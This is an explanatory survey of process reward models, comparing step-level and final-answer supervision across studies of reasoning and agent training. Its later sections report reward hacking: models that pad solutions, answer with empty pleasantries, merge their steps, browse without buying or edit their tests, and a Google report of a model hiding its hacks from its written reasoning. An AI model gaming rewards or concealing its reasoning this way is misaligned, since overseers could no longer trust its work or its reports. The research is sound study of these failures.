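Chen and colleagues looked for a more general preference in PRMs. They had one language model answer mathematics and programming problems and measured how similarly the answers to the two kinds of problem affected a reference model's weights. On their scale, the similarity was 26.75 without PRM selection, 29 to 29.5 when a PRM selected the answers in one field, and 30.95 when PRMs selected the answers in both. They conclude that PRMs favour responses with similar patterns of reasoning.

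The evidence is thin, because it comes from one model's answers and the paper gives no margin of error. A simpler explanation is that PRMs select more correct answers, and correct answers may resemble one another more than wrong ones do, because there are many ways to be wrong. Comparing the selected answers with other correct answers would separate the two effects. If the preference is real, it may still be useful. In the same study, a PRM trained on mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of programming problems from 81.1 to 86.0 percent, so what it had learned was not specific to mathematical writing.

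### A check to run on a set of pairs

Anyone with a set of preference pairs can test how well length predicts the winner. Singhal and colleagues use the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer, and the same calculation works for other features:

1. Count the pairs in which the preferred solution is longer, and add half the number of ties.
2. Divide by the total number of pairs. If the result is below 50 percent, subtract it from 100, because a consistent preference for shorter solutions is just as easy to learn.
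3. Repeat this for the number of steps, the use of bold type or lists, and the model that wrote each solution.

Suppose that the preferred solution is longer in 620 of 1,000 pairs, shorter in 330 and equally long in 50. Picking the longer solution, and guessing when the lengths are equal, would then identify the winner 64.5 percent of the time on average. With 1,000 independent pairs, chance alone would rarely take the figure above about 53 percent. Pairs that reuse the same solutions are not independent, so a dataset like the one for *LLaMA-Berry* needs a wider margin to rule out chance.

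The calculation should also be done separately for each subject. If longer solutions win 70 percent of the algebra pairs and 30 percent of an equal number of geometry pairs, the overall figure is 50 percent, but a reward model can still learn to favor longer solutions in algebra and shorter ones in geometry. A classifier trained on all the features together can find combinations that are missed when each feature is checked alone, as it did for the OLMo2 pairs. It should be tested on problems that were not in its training data.

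Labels that often favor longer solutions are not necessarily wrong, since longer solutions may be better. To check whether a reward model relies on length, researchers can compare its accuracy on test pairs where the better solution is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the better solution is shorter. If its accuracy is 90 percent on the first group and 60 percent on the second, and the problems are about equally hard, the model is probably relying on length.

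## Are reward models better when trained on steps than on final answers?

Of the first two studies to compare the methods, one found that training on steps barely improved the choice of answers on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and the other found a clear improvement on the competition problems of MATH. Later work suggests that the benefit also depends on what the reward model is used for. Reward models trained on final answers often choose solutions about as well as those trained on steps, but they are usually much worse at finding where a solution goes wrong.

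### Little difference on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to imitate GSM8K's reference solutions. It wrote 96 solutions to each of 1,319 test problems, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or by a vote weighted with a reward model's scores:

| Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Trace errors (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
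| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

The low end of each range counts only solutions that both annotators marked as flawed, and the high end counts those that either did. The PRM leads by about nine problems out of 1,319 on final answers, and by about two solutions out of the 200 checked for each method on trace errors. Neither difference is large enough to show that the PRM was better.

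The comparison was also less direct than it appears, because the table compares an ORM with the same ORM after a small amount of process supervision. Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 graded solutions, too few to train a PRM from scratch, so they continued training the ORM on the step grades.

The ORM seems to have learned to judge steps without step labels. On 913 steps, its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but the outcome labels it was trained to predict only 77 percent of the time. In pen solution C, for example, an ORM would probably rate the first two steps as correct, although their outcome labels are "incorrect". Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

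The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning with the reward models. Training with the ORM gave 12.7 percent wrong answers and 3.4 percent trace errors, compared with 12.9 and 3.8 percent for the PRM. Final-answer labels produced better reasoning when used to train an ORM than when used directly as the reward. A language model that started from five worked examples and was rewarded directly for right answers had trace errors in 12.4 percent of its right answers, even with an ORM choosing among its solutions. When the ORM supplied the reward instead, the figure fell to 5.5 percent.

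### A clear gain on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used each method to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the ORM and 69.6 percent for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. The PRM also led at all five levels of difficulty, which were based on how often the language model solved each problem. On the easiest group, the ORM became slightly less accurate with more solutions, much like the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues.

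The training sets behind these figures differ in more than their labels. OpenAI trained the PRM on PRM800K, most of whose solutions it had selected because they were wrong but convincing. It trained the ORM on 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large that shared no solutions with PRM800K. OpenAI was trying to build the best reward model it could of each kind, so the 5.8-point gap reflects both the step grades and the selection of solutions. Some of the ORM's labels were also wrong, because checking only final answers marked solutions like B as correct.

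To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on identical solutions. As in their simulation of active learning, the large PRM did the grading. It counted a step as wrong if it gave the "negative" grade a probability above 20 percent. The solutions then received three kinds of label, shown here for the pen problem on the assumption that the grader makes no mistakes:

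| Solution | Step labels from the large PRM | One label from the large PRM | One label from the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No error | Correct | Correct |
| B | First error at step 1 | Incorrect | Correct |
| C | First error at step 3 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| D | First error at step 1 | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Step labels produced the best reward model at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, when the models chose among 500 solutions. Single labels from the large PRM came second and final-answer labels third. The gap between second and third reflects the harm done by solutions like B, while the gap between first and second reflects the value of knowing where the mistake is. The large PRM supplied both the step labels and the second-place single labels, so its greater ability does not explain the gap between them.

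This comparison is the study's strongest evidence that step grades help, but it uses equal numbers of solutions rather than equal spending. With an answer key, final-answer labels cost almost nothing, so a developer could collect far more of them for the price of a set of human step grades.

### New exams and other subjects

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large reward models on exam questions published after their language model's training data ended. Most came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school pupils take for college credit, and the rest from the AMC mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions:

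| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM led on every exam, including two in subjects that PRM800K does not cover. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so it transferred less well. But the samples are small, and the PRM's lead over majority voting is five questions in chemistry and two in physics. The exams also involve a lot of calculation, so they are a mild test of transfer to other kinds of reasoning.

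Few PRMs are trained on reasoning outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of test problems in logic and science, identifies only two open PRMs trained exclusively on non-mathematical reasoning. The mathematical PRM that Chen and colleagues tested also helped to choose better programs, which is some evidence that training on mathematics transfers to programming.

### Why the two studies differ

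Lightman and colleagues attribute the different results to the amount of process supervision. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision led to similar accuracy, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. Process supervision led to higher accuracy when both methods had the same number of solutions. The small models showed this advantage too, so it does not depend on a language model as capable as GPT-4.

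Problem difficulty probably matters too. If a language model fails a problem 95 percent of the time, labeling another attempt "wrong" adds little information, but the position of the first mistake is still useful. Lightman and colleagues make this argument for hard problems in general. On GSM8K, by contrast, outcome labels were enough for the ORM to judge most steps correctly, so step grades had less to add. Neither study varied difficulty while keeping the amount of supervision fixed, so the size of each effect is unknown.

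### The theoretical case for final answers

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, question whether step labels have any basic statistical advantage. In their model, a solution has H steps, and each step earns a reward. Process data record the reward of every step, while outcome data record only the sum.

Their method fits step rewards to the totals. It takes a set of candidate reward functions and picks the one that minimises

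sum over solutions of (predicted total − observed total)²

A policy is a way of choosing each next step, as a language model does. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every policy:

|predicted average total − true average total| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / M)

Here M is the number of solutions in the data and K is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage by comparing how often the new policy and the policy that produced the data take a given step in a given state. It is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second. A large C means that the new policy takes steps that are rare in the data.

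A developer can therefore split the outcome data in half, fit step rewards on one half, use them to fill in the missing rewards in the other, and run any method designed for process data. The result is worse by at most roughly the bound above. The proof shows that if the predicted totals are accurate, the partial totals before and after a commonly visited state must also be fairly stable, because otherwise their variation would show up in the totals.

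The result depends on several assumptions:

- The data come from a single policy, and the developer collects them before training.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- What happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen step.
- The data cover the steps that any policy under consideration might take.

The coverage assumption is the hardest to meet for language models. Suppose a solution consists of ten choices between two options. The data contain each option half the time, and the new policy always takes the first. If both options lead to the same next state at each step, C is 2. If the state includes all the text so far, the new policy ends up on one of 1,024 possible paths, and C is 1,024. As Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge in their analysis of DPO, the state in a language model normally does include all the text so far. The usual guarantees for process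 data also depend on C, so a large C removes much of the guarantee for both kinds of label. The theorem is then little help in estimating how many labels either kind would need in practice.

It also leaves out factors that grow as a power of H. The bound contains H^(3/2), so the number of solutions needed for a given accuracy can grow with H³, which is 1,000 for a ten-step solution. This is a worst case, but "no harder up to polynomial factors" could still mean a much larger dataset. The theorem extends to preference pairs that follow the Bradley-Terry model, though this adds a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the total reward.

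More important for PRMs, the theorem concerns total rewards, not the rewards for individual steps. For pen solution A, step rewards of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 give the same total as 0, 0 and 1. Errors of opposite sign in different steps can also cancel out in the total. A reward function may therefore be good enough to train a policy that reaches right answers and still be poor at locating mistakes. If the outcome is whether the answer is right, solution B gets the full reward despite its wrong first step, so a reward function can fit the totals perfectly without marking that step as wrong.

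### Adding up step scores

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also examine which step scores can safely serve as rewards. Reinforcement learning adds the rewards from all steps, and success scores behave badly when added. Take an invented problem with two routes and a weak model that always chooses the familiar one, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. The unfamiliar route always works if the second step is right, but the weak model seldom finds that step:

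| Route | Chance of success after step 1 | After step 2 | Sum of success scores | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, right second step | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Adding the success scores ranks the familiar route higher, although the other route is better. Adding the advantages, which are the changes in the chance of success, ranks the two correctly because the intermediate chances cancel, leaving only the final chance minus the starting chance of 0.6.

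The paper proves both points in general. A policy that maximises any given policy's advantages also maximises the original reward. On some problems, however, the policy that maximises success scores falls short of the best possible result by at least a third of the maximum reward. Using rollout labels directly as rewards can therefore be risky. This problem does not affect best-of-N when candidates are ranked by their last-step score, because the step scores are not added together.

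### Step scores from models trained on final answers

If outcome labels contain enough information to judge steps, a reward model trained on them should be able to produce step scores. Yuan and colleagues take a step's score from the DPO formula, as β times the log ratio of the step's probabilities under the trained and starting models. Let q be the sum of these scores up to some step, and r the score of a finished solution. Then

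q = β × log(average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's continuations)

This follows from the fact that the trained model's probabilities for all possible continuations sum to 1. Suppose half the continuations from a step would score 1 and the other half 0. With β at 10, q is 0.51, close to the average. With β at 1 it is 0.62, and with β at 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, it is 0.97, close to the score of the best continuation.

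The formula is exact, but r is the model's own score for a finished solution and may be wrong. The step scores can be no better than the outcome scores they are computed from.

Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B. They tested them by best-of-N on MATH-500, averaging over three language models and N of 4, 16 and 64:

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
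|---|---|
| Final-answer labels, DPO loss | 50.4% |
| Final-answer labels, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Rollout step labels, same problems and solutions | 47.8% |
| The starting model's own probabilities, without reward training | 45.8% |

The rollout version took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version, counting both labelling and training. Adding rollout labels to the DPO version in a second stage of training did not help. The nine accuracies listed for that version average 50.1 percent. Yuan and colleagues did not try human grades, and they caution against concluding that step labels are useless, because rollout labels are noisy and a different training method might have made better use of them.

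Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, keeps an ordinary reward model and adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. The first is the squared difference between the score at each point in the text and the final score. The second is the squared difference between neighbouring scores. The first penalty pushes the score at each point towards the average final score of the continuations from that point. For example, if half the continuations end with a score of 4 and half with 0, a score of 2 gives the smallest average squared error.

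In one example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 where 8 should be. The ordinary reward model's scores fluctuate throughout the answer. With the penalties, the score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct.

On general preference data, Nikulkov tested whether a reward model could predict the better of two answers from only the first half of each. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 51.1 percent with the ordinary loss to 84.7 percent with the penalties, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 92.5 percent. The method of Yuan and colleagues reached 79.8 percent on half answers but lowered accuracy on complete ones to 84.4 percent.

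These scores still estimate success rather than correctness. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia and colleagues (not the group behind the theorem) try to estimate correctness by assuming that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. Their best-of-N results on MATH-500 seem to contradict those of Yuan and colleagues. Averaged over three language models and N of 8, 32 and 64, their method scored 55.2 percent, a PRM trained on rollout labels scored 53.8, and the method of Yuan and colleagues scored 49.6, slightly below majority voting at 50.2.

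Each paper's own method performed best in its experiments, but the two papers used different training solutions and starting models, so it is still unclear which way of using final answers works best. In both papers, the best method needed no step labels and beat training on rollout labels for the same solutions.

### Using both kinds of label

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines a small set of human step grades with many final-answer labels. For every step, the model predicts two probabilities. The break probability is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was sound until then, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes reasoning that was already flawed. The chance that the reasoning is sound after a step is then

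sound now = sound before × (1 − break) + flawed before × repair

Consider pen solution E, which first multiplies where it should divide and then corrects itself. With invented probabilities, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step of solution E | Break | Repair | Chance that the reasoning is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 groups | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| 36 × 2 = 72 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 72 dollars is far too much; divide instead: 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

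Step grades train the value after each graded step, while final-answer labels train only the last value. Since the last value depends on all the earlier ones, the final answer also affects what the model learns about earlier steps. The model can therefore learn about recovery from a mistake, which it cannot learn from PRM800K's grades. B is still a problem because its right answer trains the model to treat either the first step as sound or a later step as having repaired it, and neither is true. To limit this, the researchers took their outcome labels from a dataset that a language model had filtered for reliable examples.

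A PRM built on Qwen3-4B was trained on a fifth of PRM800K, plus three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-graded one. When guiding a search for solutions, it beat the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues by an average of 5.6 percent. Some of the improvement may come from the newer starting model, because the older PRM was built on an earlier generation of language model.

### Step scores without any labels

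*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a PRM without step grades or final answers. The researchers insert plus and minus signs after the steps of a solution and measure the probability that a general language model gives to each sign. They multiply these probabilities to score how plausible each position is for the first error. They score several solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and train the PRM to choose the positions with the highest joint score. They had to correct the method because the language model gave high scores whenever every solution's first error was marked at the same position.

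The researchers trained one PRM on solutions from PRM800K without the human grades, and an otherwise identical PRM with them. When used to choose the best of eight solutions to problems from three sets, the first averaged 60.1 percent and the second 60.0 percent.

That tie is weak evidence, because this test with eight solutions hardly separates existing PRMs. All ten in the comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8 percent, whether they were trained on human grades, rollouts, final answers or no labels. Perfect choices among the eight solutions would have scored 69.1 percent, so a better PRM could have stood out. The unlabelled PRM also benefited indirectly from human work, because OpenAI had used PRMs trained on human grades to pick most of PRM800K's solutions.

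### Finding the mistake

Differences are much larger when the task is to find the first error. These are average F1 scores on ProcessBench, taken over its four sets of problems:

| Model | Parameters | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Not public | General reasoning model | 87.9 |
| Larger PRM from Zhang and colleagues | 72 billion | Judge and rollouts, where they agree | 78.3 |
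| Smaller PRM from Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | Judge and rollouts, where they agree | 73.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 7 billion | Human step grades | 56.5 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 14 billion | None | About 48 |
| Nikulkov's reward model | 8 billion | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Weakest-link PRM | 7 billion | Final answers | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | General assistant | 32.6 |
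| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels | 7 billion | Rollouts | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | General assistant | 5.1 |

The models differ in their starting points, training solutions and cut-offs for calling a step wrong, so small gaps in the table mean little. But the gap between training on good step labels and training on final answers is large. Nikulkov compares the final-answer model with the 72-billion-parameter PRM, nine times its size, but even the 7-billion-parameter version leads it by almost 29 points.

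The gap is also wider on harder problems. Nikulkov's model scores 68.9 on GSM8K and 28.3 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, while the 72-billion-parameter PRM scores 87.3 and 71.1. This fits the argument that final-answer labels are least informative on hard problems.

A reward model can do worse with poor step labels than with none. The weakest-link PRM and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels started from the same language model and learned from the same solutions. The weakest-link PRM used only the final answers, yet it scored 12 points higher than the Math-Shepherd PRM, which had a rollout label for every step. Training on the same rollout labels with Li and Li's ranking loss raised the score to 38.1, so part of the problem is how the model uses the labels.

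Jia and colleagues also combined the human step grades for solutions from PRM800K into one label per solution and trained a PRM on those labels alone. On ProcessBench, it came close to a PRM trained on the full step grades. A model can apparently learn to locate most mistakes if it is trained on reliable labels of which solutions contain one. But these labels came from humans who had read the steps, so solutions like B were marked wrong, when checking only the final answer would have marked them right. The experiment suggests that much of the benefit of human grading comes from catching flawed solutions with right answers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that with labels based on final answers, their method still falls behind PRMs trained on human grades.

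General language models appear at both the top and bottom of the table. The small ones grade solutions poorly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's F1 of 5.1 means that it failed almost completely on the flawed solutions, the flawless ones, or both. Training a model of that size as a PRM greatly improves its grading, even with final-answer labels alone.

The highest score listed here is o1-mini's, almost 10 points above that of the best dedicated PRM. The o1-mini score comes from the comparison table in *GPRM*, and current reasoning models would probably do better still. Small PRMs remain useful mainly when a system has to score thousands of solutions with little compute.

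## What happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores?

When step scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, any kind of step that scores well becomes more common, whether or not the score is accurate. Training on step scores can be faster than training on final answers, but it also lets the model more easily raise its score without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

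### How step scores help training

A solution has many steps but only one final answer, so a training method has to decide how much each step contributed. GRPO avoids the question by giving every step of a solution the same value, called its advantage:

advantage = (solution's reward − average reward for the problem) / standard deviation of those rewards

If the four pen solutions earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A and B get an advantage of 1, and C and D get −1. Training then makes all of C's steps less likely, including the two correct ones.

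Early in training, a model often fails every attempt at a problem. The rewards are then all equal, and the model learns nothing about the task from them. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to carry out household chores in a text simulation and to shop on a simulated website. In the first round, every attempt failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks. Step scores can still separate the useful steps of a failed attempt from the useless ones.

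### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, often with a discount for distant ones. If most steps earn a positive reward, a longer solution collects more. Here are the totals for pen solutions A and C, using the invented step scores from earlier, and for a version of C that opens with two harmless lines ("We need the total price" and "There are 12 pens") that score 0.95 each:

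| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 | 2.80 | 0.90 |
| C (wrong) | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| C with two extra lines (wrong) | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 4.15 | 0.40 |

The two extra lines add no mathematics, but they raise a wrong solution's total score well above the right one's. A model trained to raise that total would learn to write such lines.

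Negative scores for wrong steps do not solve the problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K to score wrong steps below zero. In one of their training examples, three lines of thinking about the problem precede six lines of attempted solution. When the step scores are summed, the first three lines receive credit of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and each of the other six receives negative credit. Training on these values makes the model more likely to discuss a problem and less likely to try solving it.

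With summed step rewards, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average score on five sets of mathematics problems had dropped from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent.

### Rewarding by the worst step

Best-of-N often ranks solutions by their lowest step score, and Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule to training. The worst step and every step before it receive the worst step's score as credit, and later steps receive nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, they approximate this by changing each reward r_i before the usual addition:

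new reward = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / sum over all steps j of exp(−r_j / T)

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. The researchers used T = 0.1, which gives A a total of 0.93 and C a total of 0.41. C's total is still 0.41 with the two extra lines, so padding no longer raises the total. In the nine-line example, every line now gets negative credit, and the first wrong line gets the most.

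The researchers trained three language models on about 8,000 MATH problems with three kinds of reward. The last column combines step scores for all the problems with an answer check for a tenth of them. The figures are average accuracies over the five test sets:

| Language model | Before | Answer check only | Step scores only | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
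| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as checking every answer, and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 percent as many updates. That saving does not account for the human grading behind PRM800K or the compute needed to run the PRM.

The combination's 53.3 percent average beats the answer check's mostly because of one small set of competition problems, AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5 percent instead of 60. On the other four sets, the combination averaged 46.0 percent and the answer check 45.3 percent. But the combination also came first with the other two language models, about 3 to 4 points ahead of the answer check.

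The table also reports results for the best saved version of each model, so it doesn't show what happened later in training. When Cheng and colleagues used step scores alone, the model eventually gamed them in every experiment. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this began at update 270, when its step rewards kept rising but its share of correct answers fell sharply.

### Empty answers and endless repetition

In the late failure, the model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This kind of PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, and a polite remark contains no mathematical error. The worst-step rule doesn't help, because there is no bad step. Checking some of the answers does help, because these responses never give the correct one.

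Another failure came from the baseline, the typical reward that training subtracts to judge whether a solution did better than expected. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting a fixed amount for each step. If two solutions each have a total reward of 0.4 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, the one with two steps is left with 0.2 and the one with ten steps is left with −0.6. The model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of grading steps. The researchers fixed this by calculating the baseline per token.

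An answer check also misses some bad solutions. In a run that combined it with double-weighted step scores, the model began to produce very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The check passed them, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to solutions that their repetition detector flagged, but the model then repeated itself in ways the detector missed.

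### Why DeepSeek did not rely on PRMs

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already decided against step rewards. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, it listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
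3. A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but judged that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation. It relied mainly on fixed rules, such as answer checks, to train R1's reasoning.

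The experiments in *Stop Summation* mostly support the third objection. The worst-step rule delayed the gaming but did not prevent it, and the remedy was to bring back some answer checking. The one-step solutions also illustrate the first objection, because a model that decides where its steps begin and end can exploit any rule that counts them. But a few hundred checked answers were enough to keep the main run stable, so DeepSeek's experience is a better argument against relying on a PRM alone than against using one at all. It is unknown whether the same mixture would work in a much longer run on a larger model.

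### Step labels that cannot override the answer

In later designs, the answer check takes priority over step scores. PROF, for example, uses step scores only to choose which solutions the model learns from. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes step labels in the reward, but only for solutions with correct answers.

Their training has two stages. The first uses problems that the model solves in fewer than half its attempts. A language model breaks these problems into smaller questions beforehand, and a program checks the answer to each. Half the reward depends on how many of these questions the model answers correctly before its first mistake, and the model gets the other half only if every answer is right. For the pens, the questions might be how many groups of three there are and what those groups cost. If the model answers 4 and 8 but gives a final price of 10, it gets a reward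 of 0.5 instead of 0.

In the second stage, the model works on the original problems. A wrong answer earns 0. If the answer is right, a fixed language model acts as a judge and labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion (going back on earlier work) or an error. The reward is then

reward = (share of useful steps) × (penalty factors) × 1 / (1 + α ln(N + 1))

where N is the number of steps and the constant α controls a mild penalty for length. Each unwanted label has its own penalty factor, 1 − λ × (share of steps with that label), with λ below 1. With invented constants of 0.3 for redundant steps, 0.5 for errors and 0.1 for α, the pen solutions would earn:

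| Solution | Labels | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Three useful | 0.88 |
| A with two extra lines | Three useful, two redundant | 0.45 |
| B | One error, two useful | 0.49 |
| C or D | Not judged | 0 |

Padding now reduces the model's reward by almost half, and no set of labels can make up for a wrong answer. But with these constants, a sound solution with two unnecessary lines earns slightly less than B, whose first step makes no sense. The constants therefore have to reflect how much worse an error is than an unnecessary line.

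Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on two collections of problems and compared the results with GRPO on final answers alone. Accuracy is an average over four tests in mathematics and science:

| Training | DAPO-Math: accuracy, tokens per answer | Big-Math: accuracy, tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 55.8%, 6,936 | 53.6%, 8,228 |
| First stage | 65.9%, 6,948 | 62.4%, 6,245 |
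| Both stages | 66.4%, 5,815 | 64.8%, 5,994 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the smaller questions, which use no step grades. The judge added only 0.5 and 2.4 points, and its clearest benefit was shorter answers.

Even when the answer check took priority, a poor step reward lowered accuracy. When the researchers removed the share of useful steps from the formula, accuracy on the DAPO-Math run ended at 58.8 percent, 7 points lower than at the start of the second stage. The judge may also have narrowed the range of solutions the model tries. On one set of 15 competition problems, the model after the first stage solved 14 at least once in 128 attempts, while the final model solved 12.

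### Credit for agents without step labels

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as opening a fridge or clicking on a product, and sees what happens. Grading its steps in advance is expensive, because each new environment needs its own labels. Fan and colleagues use no step labels. They send the log of an episode to a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and ask of each step whether it made progress towards completing the task. Their method, DM-PRM, turns the probability p into a credit:

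credit = (p − average p over all attempts at the task) / standard deviation of p

A standard deviation below 0.1 is treated as 0.1, so that tiny differences do not become large credits. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a step with a probability of 0.9 gets a credit of 1.6, and a step with a probability of 0.1 gets −1.6. The credit is then multiplied by a weight and added to the GRPO advantage.

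Each step receives credit only for its own score, so an extra step cannot raise the credit of earlier steps the way it does when rewards are summed. The agent will still take more of any kind of step that scores above average.

The agent was a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These are the shares of tasks that it completed after training:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with step credit |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, familiar rooms | 66.3% | 90.0% |
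| Household tasks, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| Shopping | 59.1% | 72.2% |

The gains were smaller, about 2 to 7 points, when Fan and colleagues added the credit to two methods that already distinguish between steps. Scoring cost less than 20 dollars per household run.

The result depends heavily on what the step scores reward. In one comparison, a simple rule replaced the scoring model, giving 1 to any valid step with a new effect and 0 to the rest. The agent learned to look around, check what it was carrying and examine objects, all of which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds, it completed 11 percent of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37 percent for plain GRPO and 72 percent with the scoring model. These figures come from single runs, but the gaps are large.

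The shopping agent went wrong in a different way, by learning to browse and avoid buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying got low scores while searching got high ones. The problem stopped when the researchers compared each step only with others of its kind, such as one purchase with another.

DM-PRM is not fully independent of outcomes, because the last line of each log given to the scoring model records whether the episode succeeded. But the scores don't just reflect the outcome. Fan and colleagues found that, in the household tasks, the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, and that useless actions scored the same in successful and failed episodes. However, the runs lasted 150 rounds, which may be too few to show whether the model would learn to game the scores. The PRM in *Stop Summation* seemed to work well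 for longer than that before the model began to game it.

### The argument that step rewards are safer

Process supervision was originally motivated by safety as well as accuracy. Lightman and colleagues argue that it is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, whereas outcome supervision rewards any process that produces the right result. A model trained on endorsed steps should also be easier to understand. They add that safety measures often make a model less capable, which discourages developers from using them, but that process supervision was more accurate than outcome supervision in their experiments.

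Uesato and colleagues also argue that step-level rewards can discourage tampering. If a programming agent is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, it can earn that reward by editing the tests, so an early step that gives it access to them can lead to reward later. If the reward for each step instead depends only on whether a grader approves of that step, the agent gains nothing from interfering with a later measurement, and a grader who sees it edit the tests can reject that step.

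This protection depends on how credit is assigned. If a step also earns the rewards of later steps, the agent again has a reason to influence how those steps are graded. This happens when rewards are summed, and also under the worst-step rule, which passes the lowest score back to every earlier step. DM-PRM comes closer to what Uesato and colleagues intended because it credits each step only for its own score, but it adds this credit to a reward for the outcome. *SCOPE-RL* makes the whole reward conditional on the outcome.

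Checking the final answer is the most effective known remedy for gamed step scores, but it brings back the pressure to get results that process supervision was meant to remove. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a model cannot alter the answer key, but it matters more for agents that can affect how their success is measured.

### When pressure changes only the words

Endorsed reasoning is safer only if the written steps reflect what the model is doing. Training on the text can break that connection, as Google found when it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning in a small training run. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

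According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

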